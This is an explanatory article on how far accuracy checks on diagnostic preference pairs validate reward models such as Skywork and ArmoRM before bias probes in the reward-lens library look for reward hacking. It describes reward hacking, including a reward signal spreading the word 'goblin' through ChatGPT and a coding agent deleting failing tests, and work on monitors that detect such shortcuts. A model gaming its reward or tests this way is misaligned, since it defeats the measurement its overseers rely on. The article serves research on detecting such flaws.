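# Accuracy checks on diagnostic preference sets before testing a reward model for reward hacking

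## Reward models, hacking detectors and the accuracy check

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of AI chatbots use it as a stand-in for human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect judgements about responses, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. If the reward model gives higher scores for something irrelevant, such as length, the language model can learn to supply it.

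Researchers who study such flaws often begin with an accuracy check. They assemble a diagnostic set of response pairs that should be simple and vary in known ways, then confirm that the reward model scores the better response higher in almost every pair. They do this before studying the model's biases or internal workings, because a bias measured in a model that cannot rank easy pairs would be hard to interpret. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports such a check on two reward models, which ranked 93.5% and 94.2% of the pairs correctly.

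### From preference pairs to a score

The raw material for training is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label on the better one. The label may come from a person or from another model. To learn from such pairs, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of responses A and B. The probability that a judge picks A is then

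P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the network to make the labelled choices probable. For each pair, it lowers the loss −ln σ(r_better − r_worse), the form *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives for its models.

Suppose the better response scores 2 and the worse one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a judge picks the better response, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes hard to reverse the order. Once the better response leads by 5 points, the loss is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no influence on training. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result as 2 and 1, and a single score can't be interpreted without another to compare it with.

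The margin is the score of the better item in a pair minus the score of the worse one. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so random scoring gets about 50%. The size of the margin doesn't affect accuracy.

An accuracy figure discards the margin between two responses' scores, as the demonstration that Skywork publishes with its models shows. The prompt is a children's arithmetic problem about sharing apples. One response reaches the right answer, 3 apples each, and the other miscounts the siblings and gets 4. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scores the two responses at 13.69 and −9.19, a margin of about 22.9. Its 27-billion-parameter model scores them at 0.56 and −8.5, a margin of about 9.1. Both models rank the pair correctly, so they get the same credit for it in an accuracy figure. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the smaller model's margin implies that a judge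 would pick the wrong answer about once in 8.6 billion comparisons, and the larger model's implies about once in 8,600. Neither rate should be taken literally, but they differ by a factor of about a million.

Training for wider margins also does not necessarily raise accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried seven other losses on their larger model, and none beat plain Bradley–Terry on average accuracy over RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. Margins still carry useful information. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for new training data by searching for eight pairs similar to each one that their current model ranked wrongly. Their rule sets the number at four for a pair ranked correctly with a probability of only 0.55 and at one for a probability of 0.99, although both pairs count equally towards accuracy.

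The score itself comes from a simple last step. A language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. An ordinary chatbot uses the final hidden state to choose the next word. To make a reward model, developers remove the part that chooses words and attach a reward head, a linear layer that computes

r = w_r·h + b,

where h is the final hidden state at the last token, w_r is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. For two responses A and B the constant cancels, and the margin is w_r·(h_A − h_B). Anything about a response that shifts the hidden state along w_r will shift the score, whether it is correct arithmetic or a row of bullet points.

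### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) formally defines it as training that raises the score, R, while lowering the true preference, R*, which nobody observes directly. The training pushes a language model towards a high R, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

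OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a reward signal favouring particular words. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses, and its use kept growing in later models. Staff traced much of the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that a reward signal meant to encourage the personality's playful style tended to favour the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting.

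A creature word serves here as a cue, meaning a surface property that a reward may favour instead of quality. Length is a more familiar example. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that write longer answers than necessary because the reward model favours length regardless of quality.

OpenAI's comparison also shows a rough way to look for a cue, which is to compare the scores of two responses to the same task, one with the suspect property and one without. But two naturally produced responses will differ in other ways as well. A bias probe is a pair of responses written to differ in only one cue, so that a difference in score can be attributed to that cue.

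### Three kinds of "hacking detector"

Researchers use the phrase "hacking detector" for at least three different things, and an accuracy figure means something different for each.

One kind of test uses bias probes to find which cues a reward model rewards and to estimate how far each one moves the score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. In one test, they put a phrase of doubt ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is") in front of an otherwise identical answer. When the correct answer carried the phrase, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

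The phrase can also refer to using reward scores to flag bad outputs. Here the reward model is used to test the language model that wrote the responses, and a low score marks a response for inspection. This method misses the outputs that are most important to catch, because a response that successfully hacks the reward model gets a high score from it.

Many researchers now use a general-purpose language model to read outputs and flag reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on 5,021 tasks and responses. The best had an accuracy above 93%, but the four strongest did 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points worse on multi-step records of tool use than on the other material. Accuracy here is the share of outputs correctly classed as hacking or not hacking. It measures something different from Nadaf's 93.5%, which is the share of pairs in which the better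 response got the higher score, and those pairs need not contain a hack.

Other groups train a classifier on a model's internal activity. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, recorded a coding agent as it wrote programs, labelled 173,561 of its attempts for shortcuts such as deleting a failing test, and trained classifiers to recognise the shortcuts from the agent's hidden states. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its monitor on one model tuned on benign data and one tuned on reward-hacking examples, then applies it to models tuned on mixtures of the two. Both papers use hidden states from the model that writes the output, whereas *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* trains an "Auditor" to detect exploits from the reward model's representations.

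The main subject here is the test of cues, and from now on "hacking detector" means that test unless otherwise noted. Nadaf's library provides this test under the same name.

### The reward-lens library

The reward-lens library adapts tools for studying the insides of text-generating models to reward models. Nearly all of them rely on w_r. In the models that Nadaf tested, each of 32 layers has two components, an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP), and each component adds its own contribution to the running hidden state. The final hidden state is therefore a sum, and because the reward head is linear, the score splits into a matching sum:

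r = w_r·h_embed + Σ (w_r·attn_ℓ + w_r·mlp_ℓ) + b.

Here h_embed is the hidden state before the first layer, and ℓ runs over the layers. The tools are these:

- The Reward Lens applies w_r to the hidden state after every layer, to show at what depth the margin between two responses appears.
- Attribution reports the separate terms of the sum, that is, how much each component adds to the score along w_r.
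- Activation patching replaces one component's activity on a response with its activity on the other response in the pair, reruns the model, and measures the change in score.
- Bias probes, which make up the library's hacking detector, compare scores for responses meant to differ only in length, confidence, formatting, repetition or sycophancy (flattering agreement with a false claim).
- Concept analysis takes the average difference in hidden states between examples with and without a property, such as hedging, and measures both how closely this concept direction lines up with w_r and how the score changes when the direction is added to the hidden state.
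- Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a hidden state from a few active features out of a large dictionary, allow a user to read off how far each feature points along w_r.

Nadaf had not yet run the sparse-autoencoder analysis on either model. The library also includes a module of curated preference pairs, which the *reward-lens* page describes as material for controlled experiments on helpfulness, safety, verbosity, sycophancy, formatting and confidence.

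### The two reward models

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is the simpler of the two. Liu and colleagues replaced the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a randomly initialised reward head and trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The model returns one score from one set of weights, so the formula r = w_r·h + b describes it directly. The "v0.2" refers to the second version of the training data, from which the developers removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, leaving roughly 77,000.

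ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, by Wang and colleagues, reaches its score in two stages. It first predicts 19 separate ratings, for objectives such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the gate, then reads the prompt and decides how much each objective should count. Safety should weigh heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, for instance, and lightly when it asks for help with mathematics. Because most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, Wang and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each, sized so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The final score is

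R = Σ g_i(x)·(r_i − λ_i·r_verbose),

where r_i is the rating on objective i, λ_i is the size of the correction, and g_i(x) is the weight that the gate gives to that objective for prompt x. The gate's weights are never negative and add up to 1.

ArmoRM's gate weights are fixed for any one prompt, so its score is still a weighted sum of the hidden state. But the weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model has no single w_r. The library instead uses the plain average of the 19 objectives' weight vectors, which Nadaf describes as an approximation. An accuracy check does not need this average, because accuracy depends only on the model's scores.

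The two models also score on very different scales. Nadaf measured an average margin size of 4.5 to 9.4 points for Skywork, depending on the type of pair, and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A margin of 0.1 would be negligible for Skywork and large for ArmoRM, which is a practical reason to report accuracy when comparing them.

ArmoRM and Skywork are also not independent. By Liu and colleagues' counts, ArmoRM's scores supplied the labels for about 73% of the pairs in the first version of Skywork's training data, and removing the overlapping pairs lowers that share only slightly. Skywork learned which responses are better largely from ArmoRM. Agreement between the two models about a set of pairs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated models would be.

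### The sentence in section 5.1

The main data for the experiments in Nadaf's paper are about 695 preference pairs per model from RewardBench, covering helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In one sentence of Section 5.1, labelled "Sanity check", Nadaf also reports that Skywork reaches 93.5% accuracy on the curated diagnostic preference set and ArmoRM reaches 94.2%. Nadaf concludes that "neither model is confused on the controlled probes" used by the hacking detector and the concept extractor.

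The sentence uses "so" to draw an inference from a measurement of how better and worse responses rank in a diagnostic set. The inference is about the probes of two particular tools, one of which looks for responses that score higher for the wrong reasons. What can a reader conclude from the sentence?

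## Finding out what the accuracy figure measured

To judge what the two percentages support, a reader needs to know where the preference pairs came from, how many there were, who decided which response was better, whether the reward model had seen them in training, and whether the later tools use the same pairs. Nadaf does not state the size of the set, which makes the other answers harder to determine, but some arithmetic narrows the possibilities considerably.

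### The three sets of pairs in reward-lens

At least three collections of pairs appear in the reward-lens work, and the sentence in Section 5.1 could plausibly refer to any of them.

| Set | Topics | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench pairs | helpfulness, safety and correctness (200 each), verbosity (95) | about 695 | main experiments on the models' internals |
| Shipped diagnostic pairs | helpfulness, safety, verbosity, sycophancy, formatting, confidence | not stated | controlled experiments by users of the library |
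| Default bias probes | length (3), confidence (2), formatting (2), sycophancy (2), repetition (1) | 10 | the hacking detector |

The phrase "curated diagnostic preference set" fits the shipped pairs best, since the library keeps them in a module called `diagnostic_data` and Nadaf describes them there as curated. But Nadaf also proposes to fix the detector's tiny samples by making "the diagnostic preference set" 10 to 30 times larger, and there the phrase seems to mean the ten probes. The concept extractor adds to the ambiguity because it relies on its own examples with and without six properties, including formality and hedging, neither of which is a topic in the shipped set.

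The RewardBench pairs are easier to trace. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs in four main categories, each divided into subsets. One subset, AlpacaEval Length, has exactly 95 pairs and is probably the source of the verbosity pairs. The 200 safety pairs could be the two refusal subsets, which have 100 pairs each, or a sample from all 740 safety pairs. The choice matters because some safety subsets are much harder than others.

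### Working back from the percentages

The two figures cannot be accuracy on the detector's default probes, because a model that ranks ten pairs can only score a multiple of 10%, not 93.5%. The detector's own results also support this. ArmoRM gave higher average scores to the confident and the formatted versions, so it must have preferred the biased version in at least two of the ten probes. If the neutral version counts as the better one, ArmoRM's accuracy on the probes was at most 80%.

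The two reported accuracies limit how large the set could have been, assuming that both models ranked the same n pairs, that there were no ties, and that each figure is the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. The accuracies differ by 0.7 percentage points, so the difference before rounding was between 0.6 and 0.8 points. It must also correspond to a whole number of pairs. If one model ranked one more pair correctly than the other, n must be between 126 and 166, and only 138, 139, 154 and 155 reproduce both rounded figures. If it ranked two more correctly, n must be more than 250, and the smallest size that works is 260.

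The smallest set that could give both percentages has 138 pairs, of which Skywork would have ranked 129 correctly (93.48%) and ArmoRM 130 (94.20%). A set of 100, 200 or 250 pairs could not give these percentages.

The RewardBench pairs also fit the reported accuracy figures. With 695 pairs, 650 correct gives 93.53% and 655 correct gives 94.24%. This is weak evidence that these pairs were used, because about half of all set sizes between 600 and 800 would fit equally well.

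Each of the assumptions could be wrong. If the models ranked different sets, as few as 31 pairs could produce 93.5%, and as few as 52 could produce 94.2%. If Nadaf averaged the accuracies of several categories instead of pooling the pairs, the calculation doesn't apply. Such averages are common. Lambert and colleagues, for example, compute RewardBench's overall score by averaging over categories, so a pair in a small category counts for more than a pair in a large one.

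Anyone who installs the library can settle most of this. The function `get_diagnostic_pairs` returns the shipped pairs for a list of topics, so a user can request all six topics, count the pairs, score them with both models and compare the results with 93.5% and 94.2%. If there are 138 or 154 pairs, the shipped set is a strong candidate for the source of the figures, and matching accuracies would nearly prove it. If there are 60, the figures came from other data or a different calculation. The test should use the same release as the paper, since a later one may contain different pairs.

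Whichever set the accuracy figure came from, it was not the ten default probes. In that sentence, Nadaf therefore applies a result from one set of pairs to another.

### How precise the figure is

Even with the right set in hand, 93.5% is an estimate. Another set of pairs of the same kind would have produced a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the accuracy that the model would have over a very large supply of such pairs, and for a share close to 100% the Wilson interval is a good choice. The textbook "plus or minus" formula is symmetrical and can run past 100%. With p as the observed accuracy, n as the number of pairs and z = 1.96, the limits of the Wilson interval are

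(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For Skywork, 129 correct out of 138 gives an interval from 88.1% to 96.5%, and 650 correct out of 695 gives one from 91.4% to 95.1%. Both are far above the 50% that random scoring would reach, so uncertainty about the number of pairs hardly affects the claim that Skywork can rank pairs of this kind. It matters more for a pass mark such as 90%, which Skywork would clearly meet with 695 pairs but might not with 138.

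The difference between the two models is too small to interpret. It amounts to one pair out of 138, or five out of 695. The evidence for ArmoRM would be strongest if the models disagreed on only those five pairs and ArmoRM was right on all of them. Even then, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided one time in 16, the same as five tosses of a fair coin all landing the same way. The models probably disagreed on more pairs, with each model right on some of them, which would weaken the evidence further.

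These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for wrong labels. They assume that the pairs are an independent sample from a larger population, which a curated set isn't. If its author wrote 20 pairs from a single template, a model that handles that template well gets credit 20 times.

### Weak categories behind a good average

An overall figure can also hide a category in which the model fails. If the set was the 695 RewardBench pairs, Skywork's 93.5% accuracy means that it ranked 45 pairs wrongly. If all 45 were among the 95 verbosity pairs, its accuracy would be 53% on verbosity, which is close to chance, and 100% on the other 600 pairs. Such a failure would be a problem because verbosity is one of the cues that a hacking detector is supposed to examine.

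The same can happen in a smaller set. If 138 pairs are split equally among six topics, each topic has 23. Skywork's nine errors could all fall in one topic, where its accuracy would then be 61%. Reporting each topic separately helps, but 23 pairs is a small sample. Even a model that ranks all 23 correctly has a Wilson interval with a lower bound of 86%.

Errors are rarely as concentrated as in this example, but milder concentrations are common. Lambert and colleagues report that ArmoRM has an accuracy of 92.2% on safety overall. It ranks every pair correctly in one subset of prompts that a chatbot should refuse, but only 79.4% in another subset on the same theme, called Do Not Answer. A diagnostic set drawn entirely from one of these subsets would give a quite different impression of the model than a set drawn entirely from the other.

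Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found a wider spread when they tested five reward models, including Skywork and ArmoRM, on ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. All five had overall accuracies between 70% and 75%, but they scored 93% or more on judgements about virtues and between 42% and 56% on judging which of two situations is more pleasant.

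### Who decided which response was better

Accuracy measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels, so its meaning depends on who wrote them. Lambert and colleagues had people verify the labels in RewardBench, and chose many pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in one of two programs. They argue that a good reward model should rank such pairs correctly every time. Older test sets record people's opinions about responses, and annotators disagree so often that accuracy on these sets tops out at 60 to 70%. A score of 70% would be close to the best possible on one of those sets but poor on RewardBench.

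Small error rates in the labels matter when accuracy is high. If one label in 20 is wrong, a reward model that always picks the truly better response will score 95%, and Skywork's 93.5% would be nearly as high as the set allows. Reading the misranked pairs can show whether their labels are wrong. Skywork misranked only nine of the 138 pairs, so a person can read them all quickly.

Faults in how researchers build the pairs can have much larger effects. Ghazaryan and Dönmez traced the poor results on pleasant situations partly to their own format, which asked the same general question every time. When they changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard test items rose to between 69% and 79%. In another part of ETHICS, about half of their pairs joined two unrelated texts. Even on properly matched pairs, one model's accuracy was only 39.4% with the original prompt,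 and a clearer instruction raised it to 99.6%. A low score on a diagnostic set can therefore come from faults in the pairs rather than in the reward model.

Who labelled the diagnostic set matters especially for these two models because ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in Skywork's training data. If ArmoRM had also labelled the diagnostic set, it would score 100% by construction, and Skywork's score would partly reflect its training on ArmoRM's labels. ArmoRM scored 94.2%, so it can't have been the only labeller, but another model may still have written the labels. Nadaf does not name a labeller for the shipped pairs in the package description.

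### Whether the models had seen the pairs

If a test pair was also in the training data, a reward model may rank it correctly from memory. This overlap is called contamination, and the first version of Skywork's training data contained a lot of it. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert (natolambert on GitHub), the first author of RewardBench, published the script that found it. The script reports a match when a RewardBench prompt and a training prompt share a run of at least seven words.

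It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of the total. Of these, 530 were in mathematics and coding, including 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts. The two refusal subsets had 63 matches among their 200 prompts, and AlpacaEval Length had 11 among 95. If the diagnostic set came from RewardBench, its correctness pairs were probably the most affected by this overlap.

The main source was Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Magpie gives a language model an empty chat template, so the model writes the user's question as well as the answer. Lambert's best guess is that Llama had been trained on some of the benchmark's prompts and then reproduced them.

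For v0.2, Skywork removed 4,957 pairs that came from Magpie Ultra. Liu and colleagues counted 445 training prompts that still matched a RewardBench prompt, down from 5,402. The number of RewardBench prompts with a match in the training data fell less, from 673 to 460. Liu and colleagues consider the remaining matches scattered and probably harmless. When they removed those too and retrained the models, the scores barely changed.

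The evidence suggests that the overlap did not inflate Skywork's scores. The retrained 8-billion-parameter model's average on RewardBench rose from 92.5% to 93.1% after the clean-up, whereas it should have fallen if the original model had relied on memorised answers. One likely reason is that the script compares only prompts. The Magpie Ultra pairs contained Llama's own responses, ranked by ArmoRM, so Skywork had been trained on many of the benchmark's prompts but not necessarily its responses.

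The clean-up of the Skywork data did not affect ArmoRM. Wang and colleagues froze an existing reward model by Hanze Dong and colleagues and trained only the layers that turn its hidden states into ratings and a final score. Liu and colleagues found that the training collection assembled by Dong's group, about 700,000 pairs, matches 800 RewardBench prompts, more than the uncleaned Skywork data did. The "v0.2" in one model's name therefore doesn't mean that both accuracy figures come from decontaminated models.

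### Similarity that word matching misses

Filtering out shared runs of words misses other kinds of resemblance. Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that a paraphrased prompt will pass the filter, and a multiple-choice question may pass if its options are shuffled or marked "a." instead of "A)".

Training and test pairs can also have the same design without sharing any text. For harmful prompts, Liu and colleagues trained Skywork on pairs in which a refusal beats a compliant answer, and RewardBench's refusal subsets pair responses the same way. Skywork should do well on those subsets. That's legitimate, but it is little evidence of Skywork's accuracy on safety pairs designed differently.

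Writing style can also reveal which answer is correct. Each mathematics pair in RewardBench contains a reference solution written by a person and a faulty one written by a language model. A reward model could rank many of these pairs correctly by preferring the human style, without checking the mathematics. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that reward models are biased towards the styles of particular language models.

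One can test for such dependence by changing a superficial feature and scoring the pairs again. Zhilin Wang did this with 154 pairs from JudgeBench, another benchmark, in which every prompt asks for the answer letter to be repeated five times. Removing the instruction and the repeated letters doesn't change the right answer, but it lowered the accuracy of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter v0.2 model from 59.7% to 53.9%, a loss of about nine pairs. A later Skywork model, trained on far more data, lost 13.6 points, which Wang reads as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. The v0.2 model's smaller loss is harder to interpret because three other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, so the repeated letters may simply have made the final answer easier to recognise.

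If the two percentages came from the shipped diagnostic pairs, the reward models were probably not tested on pairs they had trained on. Both models date from 2024 and the library from 2026, so this could have happened only if Nadaf adapted the pairs from older public data. Newer reward models could have trained on the pairs, because they are now public.

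## What a pass shows and what it leaves open

If the diagnostic set behind Nadaf's figures has correct labels, pairs that neither model saw in training, and no weak category hidden in the average, an accuracy of 94% shows that a reward model ranks easy pairs well. That is worth knowing before any other test, and some later measurements depend on it. But a hacking detector is meant to show why a response scores highly, and two models can reach 94% for quite different reasons.

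### Faults that a pass rules out

Many causes of meaningless reward model scores are mundane. For example, the reward-lens library loads models through Hugging Face's software. If a saved model has no reward head under the expected name, the software fills in random weights, prints a warning and continues loading. The resulting scores look like ordinary numbers, but a model with a random reward head is very unlikely to score near 94% on a diagnostic set. A model that chooses at random on every pair has less than a 1 in 10^32 chance of getting 180 or more out of 200 right.

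A reversed sign is even easier to spot, because a model that should score 93.5% accuracy scores 6.5% if the code swaps the two responses. Without the check, a hacking detector running on the same code would report every penalty as a reward.

Faults in the prompt template are harder to catch. Skywork and ArmoRM both expect the prompt and response in Llama 3's chat format, with special markers around each turn. Scoring bare text instead may lower accuracy by only a few points, and the model could still clear a pass mark of 90%. A published score is a better check for this fault than a pass mark. Skywork's reported average on RewardBench is 93.1%, so a user who runs RewardBench and gets 88% should suspect the set-up.

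The check covers only the model's final score. If the library mistook another layer for the reward head, its copy of w_r would be wrong, but the model's scores and accuracy would not change. Nadaf guards against this with a separate test, which confirms that the components' contributions and the constant add up to the model's score.

### Giving the tools a margin to explain

Several of the tools in reward-lens are for explaining a margin, so they don't work well on a pair whose margin is close to zero. For example, Nadaf defines crystallisation depth as the first layer at which the margin, read off partway through the model, reaches half its final value. If a pair's final margin is 6 points, the depth is the first layer at which the margin reaches 3. If the final margin is about zero, the depth is undefined and the library returns no value.

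Activation patching has a similar problem. The library can divide each effect by the pair's original margin, so that a result of 1 means replacing the component removes the preference. Suppose replacing a component lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 points. The normalised effect is 0.1 if the original margin was 5, and 10 if it was 0.05. If the model misranked the pair and the margin was −0.5, the effect is −1. The component then seems to reduce the model's preference for the preferred response, although the model scored the other response higher.

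The same difficulties arise in studies of text-generating models. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which examines how a language model picks the right name to finish a sentence, replaces a denominator of zero with 1. It also takes the denominator's absolute value because, on examples the model gets wrong, a higher result would otherwise mean a worse answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) averages over all prompts before dividing, and confirms that the average denominator stays positive in every random resample of the prompts.

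The accuracy check is a crude precaution, because a model can pass it with margins too small to divide by, or while misranking the pair under study. Nadaf compared attribution with patching on one pair for each of three topics. If Skywork ranks 93.5% of such pairs correctly and its errors are independent, there is about an 82% chance that it ranked all three correctly. Anyone who runs patching can check this by looking at the margins of those pairs.

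### Positive controls

Laboratories use positive controls for a similar purpose. A technician who tests blood samples for a virus also tests a sample that is known to contain it. If that sample comes back negative, the technician can't trust the negative results on the others.

The accuracy check works like a positive control for the reward model, with easy pairs in place of a sample known to be infected. A positive control for the hacking detector would be a reward model known to favour some cue, so the researcher could check that the detector finds that cue.

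Research on the internal workings of language models has a similar requirement. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue that such an analysis is generally meaningful only if the model performs the task well. They also want the model to perform well on the altered inputs used for comparison, which is stricter than requiring accuracy on one fixed set. GPT-2 Small, for instance, scores 92% on finishing a sentence with the right name, but 6% on simple multiple-choice questions and 0% on addition, so there is little point in looking for the part of it that does addition.

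In one of the benchmark's two tracks, Mueller and colleagues also discard every example that the model gets wrong, and suggest that later versions could try to explain failures. This is reasonable for studying how a model succeeds, but it's a poor fit for reward hacking, where the failures are the main interest. A study that keeps only correctly ranked pairs discards every fooled pair, meaning a pair in which the reward model scores the worse or hacked response higher.

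### A model that reads only length

A pass can reveal little about why a model prefers the better responses. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 188 of a diagnostic set's 200 pairs. This could easily happen by accident, since a good answer often contains more detail than a bad one. A reward model that always preferred the longer response would score 94% on this set.

One reward model, the length model, always gives the longer response the higher score, regardless of what the text says. A second, the content model, scores responses by quality but makes random errors on 6% of pairs, regardless of their length.

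| Type of pair | Number | Length model: correct | Content model: expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response is longer | 188 | 188 | 176.7 |
| Better response is shorter | 12 | 0 | 11.3 |
| All pairs | 200 | 188 (94%) | 188 (94%) |

Both models get 94%, so overall accuracy doesn't show that the length model is about as hackable as a reward model can be. The difference shows up only in the 12 pairs where length and quality conflict, where the length model gets none right and the content model gets about 11. Discarding the misranked pairs would remove all 12 from the length model's results and raise its accuracy to 100%.

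Real preference data tends to have a milder version of this imbalance. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) measured how often the longer response was preferred in several training datasets, and found that all of them leaned slightly towards longer responses. The same calculation on a diagnostic set takes a few lines of code and gives the length model's accuracy without building it. If that accuracy is 55%, length alone can't explain a score of 94%.

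Real reward models also fall between the two extremes. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the same data with and without a correction for length, then split the test pairs by which response was longer. The better response was longer in 58% of the pairs. For the models built on Qwen2.5-7B, overall accuracy was 70.1% without the correction and 69.8% with it, so an accuracy check would give them nearly the same result. But the uncorrected model was less accurate than the corrected one when the better response was shorter (56.9% against 65.7%) and more accurate on the other pairs (80.7% against 73.6%).

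### The pass as evidence

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. For a result E and two possible models A and B, it is

LR = P(E if the model is A) / P(E if the model is B).

The odds of A against B after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

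Suppose the pass mark is 90%, or 180 of the 200 pairs. The length model always gets 188 right, so it always passes. The content model makes random errors, so its score varies, but it passes 99.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass for the content model over the length model is therefore 0.99, and a reader who thought the two models equally likely beforehand should still think them about equally likely after a pass.

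The same pass is overwhelming evidence against a model that guesses, with a likelihood ratio of more than 10^32. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the alternative being considered. A pass is excellent evidence that a reward model does better than guessing, but no evidence that it does so by judging quality.

The 12 conflicting pairs are much more useful for the second question. A single correct answer among them would rule out the length model, which never gets one right. A mixed model is harder to rule out. It gets 182 of the 188 ordinary pairs right but only 6 of the 12 conflicting ones on average, so its overall accuracy is also 94%. If it has a 50% chance on each conflicting pair, it will get 10 or more right about 2% of the time, whereas the content model will do so 97% of the time. A score of 10 or more is therefore about 50 times as likely under the content model as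 under the mixed model.

Twelve pairs are too few to detect a weaker reliance on length. A model that gets 75% of conflicting pairs right has a 39% chance of getting at least 10 of the 12 right, which lowers the ratio to about 2.5. With 100 conflicting pairs, that model would get about 75 right and the content model about 94, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

### Sets that support a stronger conclusion

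If a diagnostic set is built so that the better response is longer in 100 pairs and shorter in the other 100, the length model gets 50% and fails, while the content model still gets 94%. A pass on this set is therefore evidence against reliance on length.

The pairs shipped with reward-lens may partly follow this design, since their six topics include verbosity, formatting and sycophancy. Suppose 23 of the 138 pairs concern verbosity, and the shorter response is better in all 23. The length model could then get at most 115 pairs right, or 83%, so the reported accuracies of 93.5% and 94.2% would rule it out. They would not rule out a milder length bias, since Skywork's few errors could all be on verbosity pairs. So Nadaf's figures might be evidence of more than basic competence, depending on how the pairs are built.

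Any stronger conclusion applies only to the cues the set controls. A set balanced for length may still have bullet points in nearly all its better responses, and a model that rewards bullet points would then pass. Designers can look for such uncontrolled cues by trying to predict the labels from surface features alone.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes one way to do this. In this benchmark, the better response meets a particular user's needs and the worse one doesn't, while their general quality is meant to be equal. Two simple classifiers were trained to pick the better response, one using the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", and the other using length, sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation. Neither got above 65% accuracy. That is better than chance, so style carries some information about the labels, but a simple model using only these features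 could not come close to 94%. When a language model paraphrased every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Paraphrasing can leave length much the same, so this test is weaker evidence about length than the classifier.

A more open-ended search can find cues that the designers did not think of. *UNMASK* (2026) searches RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, for surface features that predict its labels. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features were properties such as length and formatting, not particular words. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it occurred. In the Ties subset, length changed the odds by a factor of two, despite a design meant to keep the labels neutral. The search found nothing in a fourth subset. There may be no cues there, but no method of this kind can certify that,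 because a set may contain cues that the search has no way to describe.

### When pairs are too easy to tell apart

How researchers make the pairs can also raise accuracy. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They made one set of pairs with opposing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant" for the better response and "You are a helpless assistant" for the worse. For the other set, they steered the model's hidden states in opposite directions as it wrote the two responses.

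With pairs made using opposing instructions, preference accuracy reached 0.99 by the third of five checkpoints for both Llama 3 and Qwen2, but with steered pairs it had reached only 0.85 and 0.86 by the last. Yet steered pairs gave much better results. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3's length-adjusted win rate was 16.1% with steered pairs, 5.9% with opposing instructions and 5.6% with no preference training. Qwen2 showed the same pattern.

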